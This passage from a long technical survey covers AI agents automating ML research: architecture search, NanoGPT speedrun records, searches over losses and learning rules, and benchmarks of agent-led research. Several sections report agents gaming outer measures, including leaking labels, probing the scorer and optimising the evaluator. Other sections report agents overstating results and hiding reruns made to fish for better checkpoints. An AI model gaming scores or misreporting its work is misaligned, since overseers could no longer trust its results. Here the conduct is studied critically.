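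A second dataset, from FedEx vehicles, supports the claim that backbones matter. Architecture explained 75% of the variation there, although a different backbone had the highest average. The 31 configurations were sampled at random, so they can't confirm that the agents discovered anything.

#### The comparison with random search

After 50 trials, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' trials after the last bug fix, when the agents already had thousands of earlier results and had known about V-JEPA 2 for ten days. The random search started with no earlier results and, with six backbones to choose from, would have used V-JEPA 2 in only about eight of its first 50 trials. A fairer test would restrict both searches to V-JEPA 2 or start both with no earlier results.

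The agents took about ten days to propose V-JEPA 2. A random search over the six backbones has a 97% chance of trying it within 20 trials, so the agents did poorly if V-JEPA 2 was an option from the start. If they added it themselves, finding it was their most valuable contribution, because a random search over the original options could not have found it.

Li also fitted a curve to the agents' running best after *N* trials:

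$$\text{best}(N)=a-bN^{-c}$$

Here *a* is the level that the search approaches, and *c* determines how fast it approaches. The fit gave *c* = 0.11, which is very slow. Halving the remaining distance to *a* takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 545, times as many trials. Starting from the 3,003 trials in the fit, that would be a total of about 1.6 million.

The random search had an exponent of 0.77, so it needed only 2.5 times as many trials to halve its distance from its final level, but that level was lower (0.976, compared with 0.994 for the agents). It had only 172 trials, too few to show where it would have levelled off. The agents' curve fitted well, with an R² of 0.93, but this is weak evidence for its shape because any running best rises and flattens. When Li shuffled the same trials into random orders, the curve still fitted with an average R² of 0.81.

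#### The bugs

Four bug fixes between February 25 and 27 produced large jumps in the best score. The first bug was that the evaluation used the wrong data split, which contaminated the test set. The second was that the training program ignored the choice of loss. The third was that it always used mean pooling, whatever the configuration specified, and the fourth was that it padded clips differently in evaluation than in training. The best score was 0.8478 before the first fix, 0.8851 after the second and 0.8962 after the third, and it ended at 0.9245 after the fourth.

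Before the fixes, thousands of trials carried labels for components that never ran. No statistical analysis of those trials can show whether attention pooling helps if the program was taking the mean all along. The agents wrote configuration files but couldn't check whether the code applied them, so people had to find the bugs. A simple safeguard is to change each setting once and confirm that the program's output changes. Li writes that these repairs drove most of the improvement over the whole campaign.

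Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Li gives 0.9245 as the best average precision, but in the comparison of search methods even random search reaches 0.965 after 50 trials. The scores may come from different data splits, but Li doesn't explain the difference. Bugs reportedly affected about 8,975 of the 10,469 trials, yet 3,003 trials ran after the last fix, and those two counts add up to more than the total. The study is good evidence that the backbone mattered most on this task, but much weaker evidence that agents are better at architecture than at tuning.

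### What speedrun records consist of

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better source for telling architecture gains from tuning gains because its history is public and each record comes with its code. The rules fix the target loss and the hardware, so a record can come from any kind of change, including tuning and architecture.

With help from Claude Code, METR classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by how hard each idea was to find. Upgrading a library is shallow, for example, while the Muon optimizer is a breakthrough because it was new research that others widely adopted. Shallow and moderate changes together contributed a factor of about 21 to the total 31-fold speed-up, and deeper changes contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. The large share from shallow changes includes FlexAttention, a sophisticated routine that a contributor only had to switch on.

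METR also asked where each idea came from. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it 1.6 times as fast. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, but a third of the later ones did. People first used up the published ideas and then had to find new ones, which brought smaller gains.

#### Sorting the records by layer

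*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025 with its time and a short description. The table uses these descriptions alone to sort the 74 improvements that took the record from 214.2 to 67.56 seconds, so a few entries could belong in a different row. The shares use the logarithm of each speed-up so that successive savings add up.

| Kind of change | Records | Share of total speed-up | Average time saved per record |
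|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | 5 | 10% | 2.3% |
| Architecture only | 17 | 24% | 1.7% |
| Optimizer or loss only | 6 | 4% | 0.7% |
| Systems only | 25 | 21% | 1.0% |
| Mixed or other | 21 | 41% | 2.3% |

In the records that involved only architecture changes or only tuning, architecture changes contributed more than twice as much in total. One tuning record, which lowered a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, saved 4.8% and raised the tuning average. The other four tuning records saved an average of 1.6%, about the same as the average for architecture changes.

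Architecture gains did not shrink as the program improved. The first eight architecture-only records saved an average of 1.4% each, and the last nine saved 1.9%. The largest gain, 5.3%, came from the bigram hash embedding, a lookup table for pairs of neighbouring tokens. But the list of records leaves out failed ideas, so the search may still have been getting harder.

The mixed records are the main obstacle. They account for 41% of the speed-up, and their descriptions don't show which part helped. The problem starts with the second record, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, according to the contest's official list. It tuned the learning rate but also changed the architecture by adding rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position.

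Contributors sometimes estimate how much time each change in such a bundle saved. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits the attention routine Flash Attention 3 with three seconds, while the record that introduced it saved 4.8 seconds and also changed two settings. It credits six engineering changes with nine seconds in total. Its estimates don't always match the record times. For example, it credits removing the first MLP layer (one of the blocks that process each token separately) with 1.5 seconds, but the list of records shows 0.9 seconds. The time a change saves depends on which other changes are already in the program.

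#### Records by AI systems

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each alongside a human. Two were systems work. Intology's Locus combined several operations on the output scores into one GPU program, and Aster Lab's agent improved how GPU programs access memory. Dualverse AI's Station made a tuning gain by raising the minimum learning rate and training on shorter sequences first. Hiverge's record was mixed, because its agent improved both communication between GPUs, which is systems work, and the gating of skip connections, which is architecture.

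The first and last of these were records 32 and 72. Over that stretch, the agents set 4 of the 41 records and produced about 7% of the speed-up. Their records saved an average of 1.0%, compared with 1.4% for the others.

None of the agents' four records was purely a change of architecture, optimizer or loss, but this is weak evidence that agents avoid such changes. By the table's classification, 12 of the 41 records were such changes, so four records picked at random would include none of them 23% of the time. METR also concludes that the agents' records look much like recent human ones. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents, so we can't tell from the records how well an agent searches alone.

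Station also found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window, which people had missed for months. The same kind of fault spoiled Li's trials. Station found it during a search that could change the training code, whereas Li's agents proposed settings in a fixed format.

Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive's system had since cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, or 3.0%, a larger gain than any of the four earlier records. Another way to avoid the attribution problem is to freeze the layers that are not under study. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that fixes the architecture. This rules out architecture as the source of any gain, but researchers still have to separate tuning from new learning rules.

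#### Two records that break the categories

The next record cut the time from 67.56 seconds to 39.9, a reduction of 41%. It added a table of short token sequences with 84.6 million rows, a new group of optimizers, lower-precision arithmetic, a loss calculation that needs less compute early in training, and a faster way to launch work on the GPUs. It also used fewer layers. Because it changed every part of the system at once, only an ablation could show which changes mattered.

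Brunborg then cut the time to 6.7 seconds. The contest machine's CPUs had been mostly idle, and Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table shows which tokens most often followed a given sequence. The network receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time by 83.2%, slightly more than the 81.4% reduction from all earlier records since January 2025 combined.

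The hints are partly an architecture change, because the network needs new inputs to use them. But much of their value comes from giving the model text it never trains on. Brunborg found validation passages, including some from *Moby-Dick*, that appear only one to five times in the lookup table's text. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, while the record model's loss is 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the total gain, however, came from ordinary text and common phrases.

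To find the source of that gain, an experimenter would compare the same network with no hints, with hints drawn only from its own training tokens, and with the full table. The difference between the last two would measure the effect of the extra text. The source matters to anyone hoping to use the idea elsewhere, because a lookup table can save time in a contest to reach a fixed loss without making the network better at other things.

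Brunborg's record is also a reason not to infer a ceiling from the sizes of recent gains. The 74 speedrun improvements before these two records averaged 1.6% each, and none saved more than about 8%. Nothing in those gains suggested that a sixfold speed-up was possible from a source that contributors had left unused.

### Changing the network while it trains

Gains are harder to attribute when there is no fixed program to take apart. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a single training run. It examines the network's internal state without waiting for a final score, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture while training continues.

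On nanochat, the agent developed a diagnostic, which the company calls the phantom gradient, that measures what the network needs but has no component to provide. The agent ranks small programs by how well they would meet that need and adds the best one to the network as a "code layer". Ordinary training then adjusts everything else, including how much the network relies on the new layer. One code layer calculates gradients of the network's internal representations as it processes text and uses them to correct the network's recent errors.

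If the results hold up, this is a better example of architecture search than choosing from Li's menu, because the agent writes the components itself. doubleAI describes the results as early, and the gains it highlights come from tasks other than nanochat. On CLRS-Text, a dataset of classical algorithms, an ordinary transformer handled the input sizes it had trained on but reached only 33% accuracy on sizes in between. Code layers raised that to 79%.

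Two of doubleAI's comparisons test simpler explanations. In one, the ordinary transformer still failed after training for twice as long, so the lack of extra training time doesn't explain its failure. The other compared layers added during training with the same layers present from the start, and doubleAI reports that the timing made a difference. This ablation is useful because it separates the effect of what a layer computes from the effect of when the agent adds it.

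A retuned transformer would be a further control, as in the gate example. CLRS-Text also needs a separate test. The coding agent already knows the classical algorithms and writes exact programs after seeing a few failures, so a code layer could contain part of the answer. Running that code without the network would show how much of the jump to 79% it can produce alone. The agent's knowledge would still be useful, but that part of the gain would come from adding a known algorithm rather than from finding a better way for networks to learn.

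doubleAI also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an existing language model, act as the agent on itself. With a code layer that reads its own internal states, its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. The matching control would give the unmodified model the same amount of computation per problem, and would choose the code layer on other problems before testing it on these.

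## Searching over objectives and learning rules

A search that changes only the settings or the architecture can compare two programs by their loss, because both calculate it in the same way. This comparison stops working once the search can rewrite the loss function. For example, multiplying the function by one half halves the loss but barely changes training, because AdamW rescales its steps to the size of the gradients.

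### Why a new loss needs an outside judge

A rewritten loss can also fall while the model gets worse. Suppose a model has to predict a token that is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came up. An agent replaces it with one minus that probability. This looks reasonable because the new loss also falls as that probability rises.

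| Probability the model gives to A | New loss | Usual loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 1.34 |

The usual loss is lowest when the model gives A its real probability, 80%. The new loss keeps falling until the model gives A all the probability. Training with the new loss moves the model from row two to row three, which lowers the new loss by a third but makes the usual loss worse than for a model that guesses 50:50.

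The model's top guess is A in both of those rows, so its accuracy stays at 80% and the change doesn't hurt anyone who uses only the top guess. But someone who generates text with the model would almost never see a B. Whether the new loss is better therefore depends on what the model is for, and can't be determined from the loss alone.

Objective search therefore needs an *outer measure*, a score that the search is not allowed to redefine. If *θ(L)* stands for the weights that come out of training with loss *L*, and *M* is the outer measure, the search looks for

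$$L^{*}=\arg\max_{L}\,M(\theta(L))$$

Autoresearch already has this structure. The agent may write any loss it likes into `train.py`, but `prepare.py` scores the result in bits per byte.

Using an outer measure takes extra computation, because the search can no longer drop a bad trial based on its loss curve and has to stop and evaluate the model. *GREMLIN* (2026), which learns a rule for training game-playing networks, used 19% of its steps of play for evaluation (43.0 million of 224.8 million).

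### Lion and DiscoPOP

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found the Lion optimizer with an evolutionary search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Three of the people behind AutoML-Zero worked on it, but this search started from AdamW instead of an empty program. It mutated the code of the update rule, trained small models with each version and scored them on validation data. Larger tasks then filtered the survivors, and the researchers simplified the winning program by hand. For a weight *θ* with gradient *g*, the result is

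$$u=\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(u+\lambda\theta),\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_2 m+(1-\beta_2)g$$

Here *m* is a running average of past gradients, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* pulls weights toward zero. Apart from that pull, the sign function makes every weight move by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradient. Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. Lion's discoverers reported up to 2% higher accuracy on ImageNet and results similar to or better than Adam's on language modelling.

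In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Lion as part of the evidence that search can automate the design of learning algorithms. They add that this line of work used compact search spaces and short proxy tasks.

A year later, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the losses, in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They worked on preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that people preferred. Let *x* measure how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer. The standard method, DPO, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−*x*)). GPT-4 proposed a replacement as code, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, and GPT-4 saw the score before proposing the next one. After about 100 losses, the best was DiscoPOP:

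$$(1-w)\log(1+e^{-x})+w\,e^{-x},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}$$

DiscoPOP uses DPO's loss when *x* is clearly negative, switches to an exponential when *x* is clearly positive, and blends the two in between. The blend has an odd dip. The loss is 0.79 at *x* = −0.12 and 0.88 at *x* = 0.07, so a model that has moved slightly toward the worse answer has a lower loss than one that has moved slightly toward the better answer. This would be a defect if DiscoPOP were judged by its own value, but the outer measure was MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions whose answers another language model grades, and models trained with DiscoPOP scored well on it. Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP also did well on tasks the search had not used, including summarisation.

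MT-Bench is a less reliable measure than the validation loss used for many optimizers, because a loss function that makes answers longer or more confident could raise the MT-Bench score without making the answers better. The tests on other tasks are therefore more convincing than the score the search maximised.

### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by acting and receiving rewards rather than by copying correct answers. People have designed many rules for turning rewards into weight updates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) showed that a search could learn the whole rule, including what the network should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The learned rule developed its own alternative to the value function, the estimate of future reward that is standard in human-designed rules. The search used only toy environments, but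 the rule could also train networks to play Atari games with some success.

DiscoRL is the larger successor, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) published in Nature as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. It searches over the weights of a second network, which acts as the learning rule. (The networks that play the games are called players here, to keep them apart from language-model agents.) A round of learning goes like this:

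1. A player acts in its game. Besides choosing actions, it outputs some predictions that nobody has given a meaning.
2. The rule network reads a stretch of play, including the player's outputs and its rewards, and produces a target for each output.
3. The player's weights shift to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The search checks how much reward the updated player earns, and adjusts the rule network to increase it.

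In DiscoRL, the player's loss is its distance from targets set by the learning rule, an extreme case of a loss that can't be used to evaluate the rule that defines it. A rule that set every target equal to the player's current output would always give zero loss, and the player would never learn anything. Only the reward in step 4 distinguishes a good rule from that one.

The search calculates how the reward responds to each weight of the rule. If *η* now stands for the rule's weights, and *θ′* for the player's weights after an update, the chain rule gives

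$$\nabla_{\eta}M=\left(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}M(\theta')$$

An autoresearch trial returns a single number, which gives little information about why a change failed. When the learning rule is a neural network, a gradient gives a direction for adjusting all of the rule's weights at once. This works only because the network can change smoothly, so a search over code edits can't use such a gradient.

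Even with this advantage, the search took about 600 million steps on each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in all, to reach the best rule trained on Atari alone, according to *GREMLIN*. Each player trained for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure with little compute and cuts these lifetimes by a factor of 200, but it does not establish that its players had finished learning. This is a risk because short lifetimes favour rules that help early in training.

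The released version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes it as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on Atari, the procedurally generated games of Procgen, and the survival game Crafter. Averaging the reward over so many games made the outer measure harder to exploit, because a rule that relied on a quirk of one game would gain little overall. The paper notes that these are all single-player settings, and treats it as an open question whether such a rule works alongside a teammate that is also learning.

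### How often agents change the objective

Lion, DiscoPOP and DiscoRL came from searches that could change only the learning rule or loss. Chi and colleagues tested what agents do when they may change everything. Their ten tasks are research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and cover supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training, image generation, pruning and other areas. The agent gets four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and can check its ideas against a proxy score that takes little compute. The benchmark then runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the model with an evaluator that the agent never sees.

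To combine results across tasks, Chi and colleagues put them on one scale, where 0 is a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 is the project's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect score. The best of the six models they tested, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect score. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166. Of these, 124 did worse than the original algorithm or produced no result.

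These low scores are weak evidence of a limit on what agents can do, because a perfect score is often unattainable. On the pruning task, a score of 1 would require a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word of the test text with certainty. An agent could find the best possible pruning method and still score far below 1.

Another language model read each of the agents' submissions and sorted the changes into those that affect how the run goes (length, settings, checkpoints, capacity) and those that affect how the model learns (the loss, the supervision, the update rule or the data). Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the run goes, and 122 changed how the model learns, including 87 that changed the loss. The submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others.

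The difference of 0.100 is more than four times its standard error of 0.022, but stronger models choose the learning algorithm more often, so part of the difference comes from the model rather than the choice. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the ordering holds within four of the five models they could check.

Three of the large gains also show how much depends on what the outer measure rewards:

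- On the puzzle game Sokoban, the original algorithm used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of boards. Several agents generated boards, labelled every step with the optimal move and trained the model to imitate it, which solved 100%. This is a good solution to Sokoban, but it works only where a program can already calculate the right answer.
- On the pruning task, agents cut perplexity from 53.4 to about 13 partly by training the model after removing its weights. The original method does no training, so part of the gain comes from extra compute.
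- On image generation, Claude Opus 5 raised an aesthetic score from 5.84 to 17.7. A frozen network gives that score, and the training program is free to optimise the same network's opinion directly. The number can therefore rise because the model has learned to exploit the network's mistakes, whether or not people would prefer the pictures.

The third case is a general hazard of objective search. If the training program can call the outer measure, the loss that scores best on that measure may be the measure itself. On supervised fine-tuning, where none of these routes was available, only two of 29 submissions beat the original algorithm, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point.

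Giving the agents more reasoning effort raised the average score from 0.094 to 0.196, and the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%. Chi and colleagues think higher effort made agents willing to attempt the changes that improve the score. The larger share of these changes probably explains about half of the improvement. If such a change adds 0.100 to a submission's score, raising its share by 56 percentage points adds 0.056 to the average, which rose by 0.102. Agents at higher effort also ran more experiments in their four hours (a median of 16 instead of 4) and less often submitted code that produced no model.

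### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

The clearest success by agents that could invent whole training methods comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This AI safety problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are.

The outer measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

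$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with true labels}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong student did no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

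Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum, and used about $18,000 of compute and model calls. Each training run took less than two hours. The researchers' one useful contribution to the agents' search was starting each agent on a different broad direction. Without that, the agents converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower PGR.

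Several of the agents' methods involve new objectives. One, with a PGR of 0.93, shows the student two answers in both orders and rewards it for being confident and for choosing the same answer each time, without using any labels. The student could score perfectly by always preferring the longer answer, so its score on the objective can't show whether it has learned the right preference, which the experiment measured with PGR.

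#### How far the methods generalised

The agents scored 0.97 and the researchers 0.23, but under unequal conditions. The researchers tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones and spent a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues say, this made the test set work as a validation set, so some of the 0.97 comes from selecting methods that happened to score well on it.

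The better evidence comes from data the agents had not searched on. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code, and allowed only the settings to change. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained guesses, which it relied on, were much poorer. This is good evidence that the agents found at least one method that generalizes to some extent.

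Wen and colleagues also tried a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, and they didn't try the 0.97 method there. So the result doesn't settle whether the agents' success holds at that scale.

#### Gaming the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with the research problem. They retrained with many seeds and kept the model that scored best by chance, found patterns in the data that revealed the labels, and inferred some of the hidden answers from the scoring system's responses. On the coding task, they got labels by running the code, which bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student.

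None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, because the agents budgeted their submissions under looser limits. Some shortcuts passed a test on harder questions from the same source. For this reason, Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets and kept the search itself on the chatbot data, which had proved hardest to game.

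### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether agents could match a specific human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a method for training a language model on its own mistakes after its initial training on text. The model attempts a problem and gets feedback, such as an error message. When it can see the feedback, it can usually predict a better answer, and training moves the original model toward those predictions.

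Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. The agents had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Their result counts as a share of SDPO's gain over the same baseline:

$$\text{share of gain}=\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score}-\text{baseline score}}$$

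On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of the method within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models reported more than they had achieved, and an experimenter who trusted their write-ups would have recorded two successes. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance produce a better score. This selection bias affects any search over noisy runs, and the transcripts show that the models knew their reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.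 The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work they were based on.

#### Models that already knew the answer

Before Owen and Bye finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never used the name in its account of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also tested Fable 5 after giving it the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original SDPO.

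These runs change what the main result means, because supplying the idea should have closed the gap if the agents had lacked only the idea. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. A noisy first test may be part of the reason. Fable 5.1 had the right method and dropped it, much as the weaker agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment dropped good ideas after one seed.

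#### What one task can show

InnovationEval so far consists of a single discovery, SDPO, a published success selected from everything that human researchers tried in that period. Most human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions would probably not have found anything as good. The score of 15% shows that these agents fall short of a notable human result, but without such a team to compare with, we can't tell whether they also fall short of typical researchers.

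A single task also can't show whether the difficulty lies in this kind of method or in research generally. If the target were a smaller innovation, the same absolute improvement would be a larger share of the gain. But agents didn't have to find SDPO itself. Any method of equal value would have scored 100%, and neither agent found one. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with more papers, which would help more than further runs on this one.

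### Research questions with no score

InnovationEval gives the agent a metric to improve, but much research starts without one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised the "shadow evaluation" to test agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

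The Princeton-led group used two papers, one on the structure of the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when a tabular model's input data has drifted beyond what the model can handle. Neither required a new training objective, but in both cases the agent had to decide for itself what would count as progress, which is the judgment that an outer measure replaces. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPUs for experiments.

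The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly motivated data and experiments, claims that went beyond the evidence, and impenetrable writing. The engineering was fine. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

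Both agents went wrong in moving from a hypothesis to a conclusion. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, saw no effect and dropped it within ten hours. The agent working on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs finished with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

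#### Could AI reviewers supply the missing measure?

The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which gave them something close to an outer measure. A reviewer built into the system, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the agent had hand-picked its examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they kept the same experiments. They also gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient.

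Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, developers could train agents against the reviewers' scores. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether reviewers can recognise good research would require a set of papers that includes some good ones. An agent optimising for a reviewer's scores would also have an incentive to find flaws in the reviewer's scoring, as the weak-to-strong agents did with a much simpler score.

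#### Objections

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues concede both points, but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the grades. They have released the reviews.

Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated research system called the AI Scientist and now works at Recursive, raised a different objection in Nature's report, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Lu thinks that the software around the model gave it too few guardrails, and that a stricter framework would easily fix some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because the second system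 wasn't strict either. Wen and colleagues' development runs are evidence against stricter frameworks, since their agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. But those agents could see from a score when an approach was failing, and a fixed workflow may help more when an agent has no such signal.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. This doesn't seem to hold for open research tasks in general. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems, and most of the 135 submissions failed its integrity checks. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed.

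### Measure, cost or originality

A good outer measure seems to be necessary. Every success described here had one, and the agents did worst where they had to judge their own progress. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a fixed problem and score change what agents can do. In its eight open-ended research tasks, the model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed agent writes the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the shadow evaluation, Opus 4.8 lacked the skills this benchmark tests, designing experiments and drawing conclusions. The measure may not account for the whole difference, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but a skill that depends on having a score could fail this way without one.

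InnovationEval's agents had a clear measure and still failed, so a clear measure isn't enough. The amount of compute each trial needed might explain the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, with public benchmarks as the outer measure. One trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best agent methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and remained effective on a benchmark that the search had not used. InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours would have been enough for 6,000 trials of that length. Training methods like SDPO usually need much longer runs, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them.

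A search can still be practical when each trial takes a lot of compute, if a large share of its proposals are worth testing. DiscoPOP took only about 100 trials, each of which trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its search space was a single formula, and GPT-4 could write a plausible loss function almost every time.

The case that originality is the limit is weaker than it first looks, because it rests mainly on InnovationEval, where the agents that knew the idea also fell short. The studies also set different standards for success, which makes the effect of originality hard to isolate. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with a week of tuning, Chen and colleagues with at most a day of work per researcher, and Owen and Bye with a discovery good enough to publish. GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain would have counted as a modest success by Wen and colleagues' standard, which was to beat existing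 methods.

A lack of human ideas doesn't seem to limit the agents on problems with a clear score either. When Chen and colleagues started their agents from the researchers' ideas, the results did not improve. This fits with evidence that a search can raise a score substantially using known components. In Prime Intellect's speedrun searches, agents beat a human baseline for learning rules without inventing a fundamentally new one.

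It is still unclear whether InnovationEval's agents were limited by the number of trials or by their ability. Repeating the task with a model small enough to train in half an hour could show which, after checking that SDPO still gives a clear gain at that size. If agents then matched SDPO, the compute needed for each trial was the main obstacle. If they still reached only 15% of its gain after thousands of trials, more compute would be unlikely to help, and the limit would be how they choose and carry out ideas.

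## Recognising when a search has stalled

More trials are worth running only while a search can still find improvements. A flat stretch in the scores doesn't show that the search has stalled, because the gaps between new best scores grow longer even when a search is working well. An assessor needs to know how long a flat stretch would last by chance.

### What to plot

1. The running best, against the number of trials.
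2. The acceptance rate, in blocks of trials.
3. The average gain per accepted change, in the same blocks.

A search can slow down by accepting fewer changes or by accepting smaller ones, and the running best alone doesn't show which is happening. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the average gain per accepted change gives the average gain per trial.

The blocks have to be fairly large. If the true acceptance rate is 20%, the rate in a block of ten trials has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 40% could easily be luck. In a block of 100 trials, the standard deviation is 4 points.

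The plot should include only trials that ran properly and tested something new, all scored the same way. Retraining the current best program with new seeds from time to time also helps, since its recorded score includes some luck.

### How often a new best should appear

The simplest case to compare with is a search that learns nothing, where every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores. The best of the first *n* trials is then equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that trial *n* sets a new record is 1/*n*. This holds for any distribution, as long as there are no ties. The expected number of records in *n* trials is

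$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx \ln n+0.58$$

That is about 5 records in 100 trials and 7.5 in 1,000, counting the first trial as a record.

The chance that no record appears between trial *n* and trial *m* is *n*/*m*, because the best of all *m* trials must then be among the first *n*. After 100 trials, there is a one-in-three chance that the next 200 will bring no record, even if nothing about the search has changed. The chance of no record falls to 5% over the next 1,900 trials.

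A search that builds on its own improvements should set records more often than independent draws would, as Karpathy's agent did. If its record rate falls to that of independent draws, the search may no longer be gaining anything from its earlier results.

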